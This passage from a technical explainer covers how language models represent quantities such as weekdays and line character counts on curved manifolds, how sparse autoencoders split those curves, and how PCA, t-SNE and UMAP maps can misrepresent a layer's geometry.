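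Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the months and the years of the twentieth century in the same way. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups by how hard they were to split, the days group came 9th, the months group 28th and the years group 15th.

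They then tested whether larger models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. In the early layers, they changed the position on the circle and set the layer's other activations to their averages. This affected the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations, so the models use the circle to represent the starting day or month when they calculate the answer. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

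In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out which month is six months after August, rather than making half a turn around the circle of months. It adds 6 to August's number, 8, and later converts the total, 14, to February. When they copied the relevant activations from a question about months into a plain sum, the model gave the predicted total in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. The addition happens in layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

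The totals lie on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. The model therefore computes with curved features, but not the ones a plot of the months would suggest.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line will break. Emails, code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a model trained on them learns to predict the breaks. The model receives text only as token numbers, so it has no visual information about the margin.

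In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, which ends "also called", has used 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model has to predict a line break. A shorter word such as "tin" would have fit. The model therefore needs the number of characters used so far, the line width, the difference between them and the length of a word it has not yet written. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line at every width.

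A probe's accuracy is not enough to decide whether the character count's representation is straight or curved. A weighted sum of the activations after an early layer, which measures position along a single straight direction, predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A set of 150 separate linear classifiers, one for each count, also had a typical error of 5.

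When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer's activations for each count, the resulting 150 points formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of its variance, although the count alone determines where each point lies on the curve. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two are active at once. Reconstructing the activations from these ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

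### Why the curve ripples

The extra dimensions help keep neighbouring counts distinct without requiring very large activations. If 100 counts are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring counts are only 0.063 apart, and a little noise could confuse them. Spreading them out along a straight line would need very large activations for the highest counts, but transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size.

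Now add two more coordinates that go round five times as fast, and shrink everything so that each point still has length 1:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2.

| Difference between two counts | Distance on the plain circle | Distance with the faster wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Neighbouring counts are now 3.6 times as far apart, although no point is further from the origin. The faster wave alone would give the same position to counts that differ by 20, but the slow wave keeps them 0.83 apart. The drawback is that counts that differ by 20 are now closer together than counts that differ by 10.

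The same rise and fall appears in the model. The vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and explain it as a compromise. Suppose each count should ideally resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. A layer could do this exactly with 150 dimensions, but with only a few, the best approximation for counts arranged in a circle keeps just the strongest waves of the ideal pattern, and dropping the rest causes ringing. Waves also describe the model's real curve well, accounting for at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best possible set of the same number of directions. Ringing is provably optimal for that ideal, but the ideal itself is an assumption about what the model needs.

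The model's computation depends on the count curve's geometry, specifically the distances and angles along it, rather than its topology. The curve can be straightened into a line segment, so it has no holes and no interesting Betti numbers. This difference may be why Olah found topology unhelpful but this geometry useful.

### Turning one curve against another

The model must next compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at each line break. An attention head makes this comparison. It computes a list of numbers called a query at the current token, and another called a key at each earlier token. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more weight the head gives to that key's token.

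If the counts and widths from the example lie on the same plain circle, the head can turn the counts forward by 36 degrees, or ten steps. A count of 40 then points the same way as a width of 50, so their dot product is 1. Its dot product with a width of 70 is only 0.31. The same turn works for every count, so the head responds most when ten characters remain. If both quantities were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, after some scaling and shifting. The products would be 2,000 for the 50-character line and 2,800 for the 70-character line, so the product would not identify the line that was about to end. The head can also handle the faster wave, by turning that wave's two coordinates by five times the angle.

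Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Before one such head's transformation, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the best matches were between equal numbers. Afterwards, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

The model uses several heads with different offsets because a single head's output is similar for some quite different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end. The sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Similarly, five heads in the first layer each contribute an almost straight piece, and these pieces add up to the count curve.

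The last step is again linear separation. Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average activations and applied it to real text. In 91 per cent of comparisons, it gave a higher score to a place where the line should break than to one where it shouldn't.

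### Interventions on the count

When the researchers removed the count's dimensions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They also edited the count in the "aluminum" example, replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to control whether the model broke the line. The same kind of edit worked for the number of characters remaining.

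In another test they tried to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of changes to computer code they attend to the symbol "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" example, without changing the line's length, disrupted the predicted break. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, most had only a moderate effect. The few that had a large effect mostly came from code, and many of these drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

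These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the count stored in those six dimensions. They are weaker evidence about the ripples, because replacing one average with another would work for any arrangement of the counts. A direct test would be to remove only the faster waves and check whether the model breaks lines a few characters too early or too late.

Other models provide some evidence. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on text of one fixed width and found that a count curve emerged suddenly, just as the model began to break lines accurately. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

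### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

The ten count features are an example of tiling, in which a dictionary covers a curve with many features that each respond to one stretch. The training objective favours tiling, as a simple case shows. An autoencoder must reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1 and is penalised by the sum of its feature activations. With four directions at right angles, a point halfway between two of them needs both features active at 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, one points straight at it, and the penalty is 1. Averaged over the circle, the lowest possible penalty for exact reconstruction is 1.27 with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

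Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worry that a sparse autoencoder could waste most of a large dictionary on dividing common curves ever more finely. If finer divisions keep lowering the training loss, the autoencoder may learn those instead of rare features. In one simulation with a single very common curve, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million of the features in the data. But when they trained autoencoders on shapes whose points also varied in distance from the origin, extra features soon stopped helping. They leave open which case applies to real models. For the count curve, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided it in much the same way, which suggests that the problem doesn't arise there.

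*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a better outcome, in which a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve and is active at every point on it. None of the five types of autoencoder tested on Llama-3.1-8B achieved this for concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. Each concept was spread over more features than its dimensions required, and the features' ranges overlapped. For years, some features followed the last digit and became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

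A list of top examples for one such feature would not show the curve. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the groups from the features alone. Grouping features by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly because features for distant parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Measuring which features tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, worked better and revealed an unexpected group that represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues consider the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing. A newer type of dictionary assigns a whole block of directions to each feature, but *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that it also sometimes splits a curve, almost always into two parts.

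### When the two accounts make different predictions

For the character count, the feature and curve accounts are largely interchangeable. The activations of the ten features determine a position on the curve, and one could describe the attention head's rotation as a long table of interactions between count features and width features. The curve is a simpler description, but Gurnee and colleagues found the features first. They had made little progress when they tried to find the mechanism without the features, because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

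The accounts differ about what happens between two values. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1 and we move a model's activations from Monday to Thursday. A straight path passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is nearby, while the path along the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's answers than straight-line distances did (0.89 against 0.53 for months, and 0.999 against 0.36 for people's ages).

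This shows that the order of the days matters, but it doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Olah suggested in 2024 that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had already found something similar in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B and reached a different conclusion. Clock times moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Gupta et al. also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and shifted the day's representation halfway towards its neighbour. This changed the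 predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a direction that separates early from late times, and lies outside the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its activations did not fall in the gaps either. They stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the days as seven spokes. This is close to the straight-direction account, except that the directions have a meaningful order.

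The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw when they intervened on layer 28, close to the output, seem to depend on the choice of layer. When Gupta and colleagues intervened on layer 2 instead, the model's behaviour stayed nearly constant around each day and then switched quickly to the next. Part of this stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those names.

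Weekdays are an unfavourable case for the curved account because there are only seven of them. A smooth curve is a more plausible description of the character count, which has 150 values so close together that a probe's typical error covers several. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

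## How two-dimensional maps of a layer distort it

Pictures of untangling usually show a layer's activations in two dimensions, though the activations may have thousands. The layout depends on the method that reduces the dimensions, most often PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Activation atlases use the same kind of map.

### What PCA keeps and loses

PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA map plots the first two coordinates and drops the others. Dropping coordinates can bring points closer together but can't move them farther apart. If a straight line separates two classes in the map, a hyperplane separates the same points in the full space. Classes that overlap in the map may still be separate in the full space, as the surface that DiCarlo and Cox drew from two angles illustrates.

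A two-dimensional map can leave out most of the variance in the data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The two directions of greatest variance held 6.6 per cent of the total, and a map drawn from them was a blur. t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same paragraphs showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

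*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives an artificial example with ten clusters. Each centre lies at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis, and the points spread around it with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. Any two centres are 1.41 apart, seven times that spread. But the centres vary equally in nine directions, and a two-dimensional PCA map can keep only two of them. In that map, the centres typically lie about 0.45 from the middle. Even if they were evenly spaced round a circle of that radius, neighbouring centres would be only 0.28 apart, so the clusters overlap in the PCA map, whereas t-SNE separates them.

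### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that preserves which points are neighbours, rather than their coordinates. It works in five steps:

1. For each point i, turn the distances d to the other points into probabilities that add up to one:

   p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²).

2. Choose each width σᵢ so that the probabilities have a set perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. If k neighbours share the probability equally, the perplexity is k. Points in sparse regions get a larger σᵢ.
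3. Average the two directions to get one similarity per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, where n is the number of points.
4. Give every point a position in the plane, and compute similarities qᵢⱼ from the map distances m. Each qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + mᵢⱼ²), scaled so that they all add up to one.
5. Move the points by gradient descent to reduce the KL divergence Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

The gradient in the last step pulls together pairs with a high p and pushes all pairs apart. Most programs strengthen the pull at first, typically by a factor of 12, a technique called early exaggeration. The search can stop at many different local optima, so the map depends on the starting positions.

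Suppose a point has three others at squared distances of 1, 1 and 9, and σ is 1. The probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, with a perplexity of 2.1. Each of the two nearer points is 55 times as similar to it as the third. If they lie 1 unit away in the map, the third must lie 10.4 units away to give the same ratio, although it is only three times as far in the data. Under the formula in step 4, similarity falls slowly with distance, which lets dissimilar points spread out instead of crowding into the centre. It also widens the gaps between clusters.

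*UMAP* (2018) describes a method that also matches neighbour similarities, but calculates them differently. In the notation of *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022), it subtracts the distance ρᵢ to a point's nearest neighbour before computing any similarity:

v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ).

UMAP always gives a point's nearest neighbour a similarity of 1, however far away it is. It also scores each pair of points separately, with one term that rewards keeping neighbours together and another that rewards keeping other pairs apart, whereas t-SNE scales the similarities of all pairs to a common total. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the most important difference in practice is that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters more compact.

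### The same map from strong and weak clusters

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that readers can't tell from a t-SNE map how distinct the clusters in the data are. The paper measures distinctness with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for points with no cluster structure.

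Suppose two clusters have squared distances of 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different ones. Then a is 1, b is 3, and the score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to √1001 ≈ 31.64 and √1009 ≈ 31.76, and the score falls to about 0.004.

The t-SNE map stays the same. In step 1, the extra 1,000 multiplies the top of the fraction and every term in the sum below it by exp(−1000/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels out, leaving the probabilities unchanged, so the same widths σᵢ give the required perplexity and every later step is identical. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, there is another dataset with a score as close to zero as we like and the same set of possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity.

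Moving each point √500, or about 22.4, along an extra axis of its own produces the new distances, because the squared distance between any two points grows by 500 + 500 = 1,000.

This construction also limits what the theorem implies for untangling. The original coordinates are still there, so any hyperplane that separated the clusters before still separates them with the same gap, although that gap is now tiny compared with the distances within each cluster. Independent noise on thousands of axes has nearly the same effect as the construction's extra axes, and a map that ignores this noise can be more useful. When Bergam and colleagues mapped two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions rose, but the map hardly changed.

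They also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original. Many researchers reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, but in tests on artificial clusters, data with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

### Tiny changes, single points and outliers

Dividing every distance by the same number doesn't change a t-SNE map either, because the widths σᵢ shrink in proportion. We can therefore divide the squared distances in the example by 1,000, which gives 1.001 within clusters and 1.009 between them. If we split the same points into two different clusters, we get a second dataset whose squared distances are also all 1.001 or 1.009. No squared distance differs by more than 0.8 per cent between the two datasets, but their maps group different points together.

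Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that any two maps t-SNE can produce for n points can come from two datasets whose corresponding squared distances all agree as closely as we like. In a demonstration with 200 points almost equally far apart, changes of about 1 per cent gave completely different maps. Distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, as they were here. But the changes were chosen deliberately, and the theorem doesn't show that random measurement errors of the same size would have this effect.

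Adding a single point can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated. When they added one point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the map. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000, while the squared distance from each point to the mean is only a little over 2,000. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and accounts for much of each point's total similarity to the others. Adding a single point affected UMAP's maps less.

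Extreme outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE can't show how far away they are. The probabilities in step 1 add up to one for every point, so even a very distant point has neighbours that pull it in. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large sample, the gap between one point and all the others is at most about 3.27 times the width of the rest of the map (or 3.27 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, t-SNE seldom showed a gap of more than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, whereas t-SNE mixed them in.

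### Limits on any flat map

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked whether any other method could do better. They started from a graph that links each data point to its neighbours. The strict form of their condition requires a map to place linked points less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least r apart. In the plane, at most five points can lie less than r from a central point and at least r from one another, so no flat map can meet the condition if a data point has 20 neighbours that aren't neighbours of each other.

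The number of such points that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues prove that for most graphs on n points, the number of dimensions must grow in proportion to log n, even if the map only has to meet a looser condition. The same is usually true when the points form pronounced clusters. In ordinary Euclidean space, the strict condition is far more demanding, and most graphs on 10,000 points need at least 667 dimensions to meet it.

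"Most graphs" here means random graphs in which about half of all pairs of points are linked. A layer's neighbour graph is likely to be more orderly, especially if the data have few underlying dimensions, and some graphs, such as a single closed loop, fit in the plane perfectly. Graphs also need far fewer dimensions when each point has only a few neighbours. The theorems don't rule out a good map of a particular layer, so researchers have to measure how many neighbours the map preserves.

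Li and Mossel show that when data don't fit in a plane, the best map by t-SNE's objective can crowd the points together. If all the data points are equally far apart, all the similarities p are equal, and a perfect map would make all the q equal too. At most three points in a plane can be equally far apart, so with four or more the only perfect map puts them all in the same place. Li and Mossel also prove that for large random samples from a high-dimensional sphere, the best map squeezes almost all the points into a tiny region. These results describe the best possible map, but t-SNE's search may stop at another one.

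### The argument in single-cell biology

Biologists use these maps to display the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, but the maps' value is disputed. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with those in the full data. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 of the 30 neighbours are shared. Changing the number of neighbours that the mapping method considers could make whole groups of cells appear or disappear.

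Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, which compared distances between and within cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE and UMAP maps. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that the test measured only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They found that a cell's neighbours in the map belonged to its own type over 90 per cent of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but under 62 per cent for the elephant and for PCA. All the maps lost most of the exact neighbours, but t-SNE and UMAP usually replaced them with similar cells.

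This is a good answer to the claim that the maps are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the gaps in them are real. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the maps than in the full data, and took this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to cell types. That may be right, but the additive shift shows that t-SNE can produce high scores from data whose own scores are near zero, so the rise isn't evidence of strong clusters. Both sides advise against further calculations on the map's coordinates.

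t-SNE also has a mathematical defence. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if the data consist of sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE produces a map in which they are visibly separate. As Li and Mossel point out, the proof concerns the map at the end of early exaggeration, with a pull that grows in proportion to the number of points instead of the usual factor of 12. The converse doesn't follow, so separate clusters in the map needn't come from well-separated clusters in the data.

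### Reading a row of maps, one per layer

Papers on neural networks often show a t-SNE or UMAP map for each of several layers and present the sequence as evidence of untangling. *HiProbe-VAD* (2025), a study of detecting unusual events in video, shows t-SNE maps of layers 0, 20 and 31 of a language model that also processes images. It describes normal and unusual clips as progressively better separated from the first map to the second, and supports this with numerical measures. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) computes silhouette scores from the two coordinates of each layer's UMAP map and finds that the scores tend to be lower in deeper layers. These scores describe only the maps, so the trend in the full activation space could be different.

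Since t-SNE and UMAP normally ignore the class labels, a map in which each cluster has a single colour is good evidence that neighbours in that layer tend to share a class, but not that a flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose a layer has three tight clusters in a straight line, with class A in the middle and class B at both ends. No hyperplane can separate A from B. If the clusters are far enough apart, t-SNE treats every pair of clusters as almost completely dissimilar and may arrange the three in a triangle, where a straight line can separate A from B. A reader of that map would wrongly conclude that the network had untangled the classes.

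A two-dimensional map can also mix groups that a flat boundary separates in the original space. When two groups lie on close parallel sheets, for example, t-SNE mixes their colours because many of a point's nearest neighbours lie on the other sheet.

Comparing layers is also difficult because t-SNE chooses new widths σᵢ for each one. If one layer had the distances from the silhouette example before the shift and the next had those from after it, the two maps could be identical even though the silhouette score fell from 0.67 to 0.004. Two layers in which all pairwise distances are nearly equal could have very similar geometry but completely different maps.

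### Checks in the full space

A linear probe directly tests whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes this test on ResNet152, using 300 classes. The probe's accuracy on validation images peaked only at the end of the network. The paper also describes a search for clusters in the full activation space, which tests, without using labels, whether the classes form separate dense groups.

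Probes need controls because a hyperplane can usually separate even randomly labelled examples when a layer has more units than there are examples. Chun and colleagues cite several studies in which probes scored well on such meaningless tasks. Researchers should therefore test a probe on new examples and compare it with one trained on shuffled labels.

A matrix of all pairwise distances, with examples sorted by class, shows how prominent the clusters are. In the silhouette example, the entries change from 1 and 3 to 31.64 and 31.76, a change the map hides. Bergam and colleagues' distance matrices revealed the impostor blood cell data in the same way. The silhouette score is also informative when computed from these distances instead of the map.

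Repeating t-SNE with different starting positions and perplexities shows which features of a map depend on those choices. A cluster that appears in only some runs deserves little trust. But even a cluster that appears in every run may still be exaggerated, because the additive shift leaves the possible maps unchanged at every perplexity.

Even when classes are separate in the full space, something other than what their labels describe may separate them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B problems meant to require three kinds of reasoning, with each kind taken from a different dataset. At layer 32, UMAP showed three clean clusters, and a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. After the researchers removed everything that a linear formula could predict from the source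 dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance level.

Each dataset contained only one kind of reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the clusters reflect the reasoning or the format of the problems. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But removing what the source dataset predicts also removes any average difference between the kinds of reasoning, so a linear probe would have fallen to about chance whatever the model represented. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to present each kind of reasoning in several formats and test whether a probe trained on some formats works on the others.
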